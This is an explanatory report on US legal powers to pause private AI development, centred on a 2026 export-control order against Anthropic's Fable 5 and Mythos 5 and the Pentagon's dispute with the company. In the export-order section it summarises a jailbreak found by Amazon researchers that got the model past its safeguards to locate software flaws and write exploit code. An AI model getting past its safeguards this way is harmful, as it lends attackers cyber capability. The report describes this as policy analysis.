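# Whether governments can make private AI companies pause development

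## What a pause would be, and what gives a government power to order one

An AI pause is a temporary stop to the training, internal use or release of advanced AI models. Pacing is a milder aim, in which developers keep building but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Proposals for either mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models. The main American developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, whose leaders were invited to a signing ceremony the White House planned for an order on AI in May 2026 (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026).

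Ownership matters because a president can end a project at a government laboratory by instructing the officials who run it. A private company is outside that chain of command and has property, customers, investors and lawyers. The sums involved are also large. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, when the company was both preparing to go public and urging an industrywide pause. A private company can also choose to pause, so a government that lacks the power to order it to may still be able to persuade or pay it to do so.

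### Training, internal use and release

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. Further training then shapes how it behaves. Staff often start using the model inside the company well before customers get it. Finally, the company releases the model, either by running it on its own servers and answering outside requests, or by publishing the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

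Release is the easiest of these to stop, mainly because it is public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what makes a released model visible: its arrival on the market, user reports, analysis by outside researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A regulator gets all of this without the company's help. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can also stop quickly by closing access. But once the weights are published and other people hold copies, an order to the developer does not reach those copies, so a government has to act before release.

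Internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn which systems a company runs for itself, and what they can do, only when the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before they test. Internal versions can also be riskier, because companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system edit code or launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, likewise find limited outside oversight while developers increasingly use their models to automate AI research.

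Internal use counts as a separate thing to stop because that research feeds the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, its own model family, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected organisations (Ball and Frazier, *Kicking the Tires*, 2026).

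A pause that only stops releases can leave a developer's research running at full speed. It might even speed that research up, if the developer uses chips for experiments that would otherwise have served customers. This research could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, in its full form without human involvement. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point.

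Training is the hardest to stop. Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose inputs, and that a developer who carries on while others pause could take the lead. Compute, the chips and processing time needed to train and run models, looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers. But Anthropic's argument is about rivals in several countries checking on one another. A government can check more easily on one known company in its own territory, because it can demand records, send inspectors and protect employees who report a breach.

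Even that government would have to define "training". Kwon and Casper point out that companies can fine-tune internal systems continuously, without scheduled versions that would provide a natural point for checks. Banning only new pretraining runs would let a good deal of improvement continue, but banning every adjustment to a model would also stop companies from fixing safety faults.

Perhaps for these reasons, people most often propose giving governments power over release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing for four specific risks. Requiring an authority's approval before a product is released is called preclearance. It does not by itself stop a company from training the model under review.

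### Orders, pressure and inducements

Compulsion means an order backed by legal penalties. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning, is an official request backed by a stated or implied threat of some other government action. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes an example from outside AI. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. In 2024 a unanimous Supreme Court held that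 these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

That ruling might do little to protect an AI developer. It concerns officials who use threats to punish or suppress speech, and a request to hold back a product on safety grounds may do neither. A company that gives in quietly may also never challenge the pressure in court. In practice, informal pressure is limited because the company can refuse. Rozenshtein reports that, by the administration's account, officials first asked Anthropic in June to fix or withdraw its model, and sent the order only after the company declined.

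Incentives use money, contracts or legal protection to make it worthwhile for a company to stop or slow development. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, already authorizes some of these. According to Ball and Frazier, Title III offers grants and loan guarantees to companies that produce critical materials and goods, and Title VII allows voluntary agreements between companies that competition law might otherwise forbid. Congress wrote the funding provisions to increase production, so paying a company not to train a model would reverse their purpose. The protection for agreements fits a pause better, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be sued for doing so. Offering a company new government contracts is also an incentive, but threatening to cancel its existing ones is pressure.

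### The president needs a law to stand on

American presidents often act through executive orders, but signing one is not enough to bind a company. An executive order announces the executive branch's policy and directs its officials, according to the legal research institute LawAI. Richards (2021) writes in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is one such act. President Trump relied on it in April 2020, though his order was meant to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic rather than to pause them.

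Whether any existing statute would support an order to stop AI work is disputed. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI lists the DPA and the export-control regulations among the more promising authorities, but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the Biden administration used the DPA's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump later rescinded. Ordering developers to stop would go much further than requiring reports, and Ball and Frazier doubt that the DPA would let a president compel developers even to hand over models for testing.

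When someone challenges a president's power to act, courts usually turn to a scheme set out by Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its maximum, and the challenger carries a heavy burden.
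- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on independent constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Authority is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

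The Supreme Court has since treated these as points along a spectrum. It also gives weight to presidential practice that Congress has long accepted. In 1915 it upheld a president's power to reserve public land without authority from a statute, because Congress had let at least 252 earlier orders stand, Richards reports. Presidents have no comparable record of halting AI training.

Jackson held that the president's power was at its "lowest ebb" in the steel seizure because Congress had already provided other ways for the government to obtain a plant, and Truman had used none of them. By the same reasoning, if Congress passed a mild AI testing law that gave no power to halt training, a president who later ordered a halt could be in a weaker legal position than if Congress had passed nothing.

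Even where a statute exists, judges may refuse to read it broadly. President Trump based sweeping tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for dealing with foreign threats in a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president or agency claiming an extraordinary new power to point to clear authorisation from Congress, and they saw no exception for emergency statutes. Three other justices reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way and thought the doctrine unnecessary, so it did not have majority support.

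An order to stop training would be at least as novel as those tariffs, and a court could hold that against it. IEEPA's wording supports a stop order better than a tax, however, because it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, and the majority stressed that raising revenue differs in kind from the powers the law lists. But the law also requires that the threat come mainly from outside the United States and that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property. An American company training a model in an American data centre fits neither requirement well.

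### What a company could argue in court

A developer that wanted to fight a pause would normally sue the department enforcing it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, doesn't cover the president directly. It does cover officials who carry out a president's order, and courts can set aside their actions if they conflict with a statute. Much then depends on which statute the officials used. Anthropic, for example, challenged Pentagon decisions to designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence contracts and from contractors' defence work. In 2026 it defeated one designation in a federal court in California. That September it lost 2–1 before an appeals court in Washington over a parallel designation under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply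 Chain Risk* (2026).

A company could also challenge a pause under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process. That usually means notice and a chance to answer, and officials who skip that step need a good reason, such as urgency. Richards found in 2021 that procedural challenges to executive orders had not succeeded, but Anthropic won in California partly on due process grounds. The argument is more likely to delay a pause than prevent one, because the government can often fix the problem by giving notice and starting again.

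The same amendment requires compensation for a taking, meaning a seizure of property or a regulation that amounts to one. The government would clearly owe money if it took over a data centre, but an order to leave a model idle is harder to classify. The nearest precedent may be a land case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. On that approach, the government might owe nothing for a pause of a few months, while an open-ended ban on a finished model would be more likely to require compensation. Even if a court found a taking, this rule would require the government to pay the owner but would not forbid the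 pause.

Free speech is the least settled of these arguments. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that how far the government may regulate code depends partly on what the code does. A researcher barred from publishing a paper on training methods would have a strong claim, and a company told to switch off a model on its own servers would have a weaker one. Published weights, which people download to run and hardly ever read, fall somewhere in between.

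### How to judge a stop

A government can win all of these arguments and still not get a useful pause, so the legal basis is only the first thing to establish about any past attempt. The second is what exactly stopped, because officials and companies may say "pause" when only release has stopped and training continues. The third is speed, which matters more for AI than it did for steel or reactors because a model can improve a lot in a few months. The fourth is duration, and Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The fifth is the cost, and whether it fell on the company, its customers or the taxpayer. The last is compliance, meaning whether the company actually stopped and whether its competitors carried on.

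## The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

The Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic is the clearest case so far of the US government using compulsion against a frontier AI developer. AP (2026) called it the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. The order kept one model offline for about two weeks and the other for nearly three. Commerce had no law written for this purpose and used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. The order therefore also tested how much of a pause those controls can produce.

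### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

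The order resulted from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then pointed out flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

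The order immediately required Anthropic to have a licence to let any foreign national use either model. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. It still complied, shutting off every customer's access to both models, including a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

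### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular destination or recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Neither Fable nor Mythos had needed a licence before June 12.

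BIS usually extends its controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented, as it covered every foreign national anywhere.

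"Anywhere" included the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The idea is that an engineer who studies a design in Texas can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but researchers on temporary work visas do.

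To follow the letter exactly, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship or residence status, and it had no reliable way to check that in real time. A payment card or network address may show that a customer is in Chicago, but not whether the customer is American or Canadian. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so the safe course was to block all users.

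American customers lost access because of a gap in Anthropic's records, not because Lutnick had ordered the company to cut them off. The worldwide shutdown is therefore a poor guide to what another such letter would do. A developer that had already verified its customers' identities could keep serving Americans, so a government that wanted a complete stop would need some other power.

### The argument over the danger

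Lutnick described the danger in legal terms, saying that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was blunter. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

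In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

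Anthropic thought the finding was minor and tried the same tasks on other models to show this. Its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other available models. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, known as jailbreaks. If that is right, requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

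Anthropic chose the comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 backing its position and asking for the restrictions to end. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order. Kessler told the committee that the government had assessed the risk, but he didn't describe what its tests had found.

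The government's position makes more sense if it was worried about what might happen next. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so Fable's safeguards are most of what keeps the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. An official who learned of one small breach on a Friday could not rule out a larger one. That worry makes it defensible to act first and investigate afterwards, at least for a few days, but it does not explain why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

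Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted this done through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It thought the letter met none of these standards. Amodei had asked for such a power only days earlier. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government had acted on one of Amodei's four risks, cybersecurity, apparently relying on a third party's assessment. It adds that his essay might hamper the company if it went to court.

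But Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish", according to the law firm Steptoe. MeriTalk quotes a milder critic, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations but wanted a clear process that applies equally to every company.

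### The return and its terms

Talks started at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and on Monday, June 15, they went to the Commerce Department in person. Nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy the government. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order.

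Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, two weeks after it was issued. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption covered whole organisations, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check employees' nationalities.

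Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back while Fable 5 stayed offline. This made some sense because the government could vet a list of institutions but not the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed, and to alter the list at any time.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, which removed the licence requirement for both models and gave BIS's new evaluation of the risk as the reason. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on July 1.

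The product users got back was slightly different because Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding work, a consequence of the order that still affects users.

Anthropic made promises as well. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick's final letter recorded a pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and an agreement to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Anthropic published a more specific list of four commitments:

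- It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards and threat reports.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing.
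- It will work with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says some of this cooperation began nearly two years earlier, so not all of it was a concession. The published list sets no penalties and does not limit what Anthropic may train. Even so, the company now knew that the government could take its best product off the market on a Friday evening. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing afterwards that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no federal statute required a developer to get approval for a model. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved.

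Anthropic continued to accept some limits on Mythos 5 after the licence requirement behind them ended. It was still coordinating with officials over when the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have the model. Semafor had reported that officials were concerned that some recipients of Mythos were too close to China.

### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations. It authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model with unusual hacking abilities fits that description fairly well.

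The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed section 4817(b)(2), which, as they read it, requires consultation among agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that none was necessary, because is-informed letters are exempt from the process BIS uses for licences. That explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not sign off, but not why Commerce could use a power from section 4817 without following the steps that come with it.

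The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, does provide for is-informed letters. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve, or end up with, military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the order also shut out Canadians, Britons and everyone else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency might get access through a customer in a friendly country, but that risk would justify checks on such customers more easily than a ban on all of them.

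Both grounds also depend on treating the model as something the regulations control. The regulations define "technology" as information required for the development, production or use of another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Commerce had come closest to controlling models in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

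The weakest part of the legal case for the order is the claim that a person who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that even potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws about transfers to cover mere usage.

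Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can copy the model's abilities by training on enough answers, access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues, by contrast, that the chance of distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into a controlled release. It draws a close parallel with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code that programmers wrote, but the regulations still leave object code out of the deemed-export rule.

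Rozenshtein suggests that the controlled technology could instead be the model's dangerous output. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to use some item that the regulations already cover, and the user clearly receives them. This avoids the problem of release, but it makes a ban on all foreign access depend on whether Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides disputed. It also does not match the letter, in which Lutnick named the two models and did not mention outputs.

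The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would close this gap by amending the 2018 statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under its control. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. According to Mayer Brown, the bill reflects a judgement that BIS did not yet have this power. But one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an older law means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt about existing law. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much stronger claim to authority over remote access, but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

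Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Once lawyers could read Lutnick's citations, their doubts became more specific. His order looks much harder to defend than a narrower one covering the weights or users with links to the listed countries, which a court might well have upheld.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the administration instead of suing, so no court had to rule on the order. The company was already suing the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk, but in this case its spokesperson thanked the administration for working quickly. Anthropic had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to prefer a settlement within weeks to a court victory a year later.

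A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company, which makes software for litigators, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so even a perfectly targeted ban would have affected them. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that its business moves so fast that it could never recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

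MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) summarises the complaint. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the emergency law that President Trump had used to impose his tariffs. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA does not let the president control. That argument had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA.

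Legion also invoked the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from the usual provisions on judicial review. Legion would therefore probably have had to show that the order fell outside the export statute altogether. The doubts about remote access gave it a respectable argument for that.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers acknowledged at the end of July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the judge never ruled on the government's theory. The timing suggests that this could easily happen again, since Legion sued eleven days after the order and the order was no longer in force a week later. A government may never have to defend short stops in court, but it should expect a ruling if it wants to hold a model back for six months.

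### Whether the same power could reach training

The order halted the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and their use by some of Anthropic's staff. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees until June 26 for Mythos 5 and until June 30 for Fable 5, but American employees could still use both models. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Lutnick did not prohibit any training, and Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force.

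Export law can affect work inside a laboratory in one way, by restricting which employees may do it. Customers' remote access to a model weakens the case for applying export controls to them, but engineers who handle its weights or training code receive the technology itself. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. BIS could send a developer a letter naming the weights and source code of an unfinished model. Every employee who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident would then need a licence to keep working on it. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq warns that a broad reading of the June letter could cover foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI infrastructure.

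Such a control could badly hurt a laboratory that depends heavily on foreign researchers, and it might also backfire. Rozenshtein notes that it could shut out some of the people needed to fix a safety problem, and that over time it would make foreign talent much harder to recruit. The government seems to have felt some of that pressure in June, because its first round of exemptions restored the foreign staff's access to Mythos 5 before anyone regained access to Fable.

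It could still only slow training, not stop it. The company could hand the work to Americans and permanent residents. When they train a model in an American data centre, nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything, so BIS has no export to license. A developer training in a data centre abroad would be more exposed, since it would have to send its code and weights there. But export law gives the government no obvious way to stop an American team from training in the United States, however dangerous officials believe the model to be.

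## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

Unlike export law, the Defense Production Act can be used on an American company that operates entirely within the United States. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic lift two limits on what the military could do with Claude, not to slow the company down. When Anthropic refused, the administration tried to cut it off from the government and from every company that works for the military.

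### The two limits

For most of 2025 the Pentagon seemed happy with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

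That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic first remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Once a model was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see how staff used it, change it or switch it off.

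Dario Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that a mistake would be grave. He also wrote that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

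Hegseth held that the commander-in-chief and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses gives itself a veto. The Pentagon also told AP that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without humans. If so, the two sides wanted the military to act in much the same way and disagreed about who had the right to insist on it.

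Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation might not see it that way. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so.

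### The ultimatum and the ban

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 pm on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead invoke the DPA, declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the company's limits.

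The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too risky to buy, while using the DPA would treat it as too important to do without. Officials had apparently dropped the DPA threat by Thursday, when the Pentagon's spokesman mentioned only ending the partnership and making the designation, AP reported. Amodei responded publicly the same day that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

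At 3:47 pm on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

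Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. So the government can stop its own use of a model in days, at least where it has alternatives. The military took longer. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. These measures did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public.

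Hegseth's post could have halted Anthropic's training if anyone had enforced it literally. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and cloud services to the military, so a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced Amazon to choose between them. Other cloud companies are in the same position. If they had all chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost most of the chips it trains on. Nobody in the administration presented this as a way to halt AI development, but the post as written came closer to halting training than the June export-control order did.

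The formal notices that reached Anthropic on March 4 were narrower, and in them Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chains, serves a similar purpose with different wording. Lin found nothing in section 3252 that allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with a company.

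### One win and one loss in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law had its own process for legal challenges. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26. She struck them down permanently on August 27.

The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the claim that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found it hard to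 reconcile that email with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

Lin held that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each of these grounds would have been enough on its own, and Lin refused the government even a short delay. Her ruling protects a developer from punishment for criticising the government, but she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

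The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

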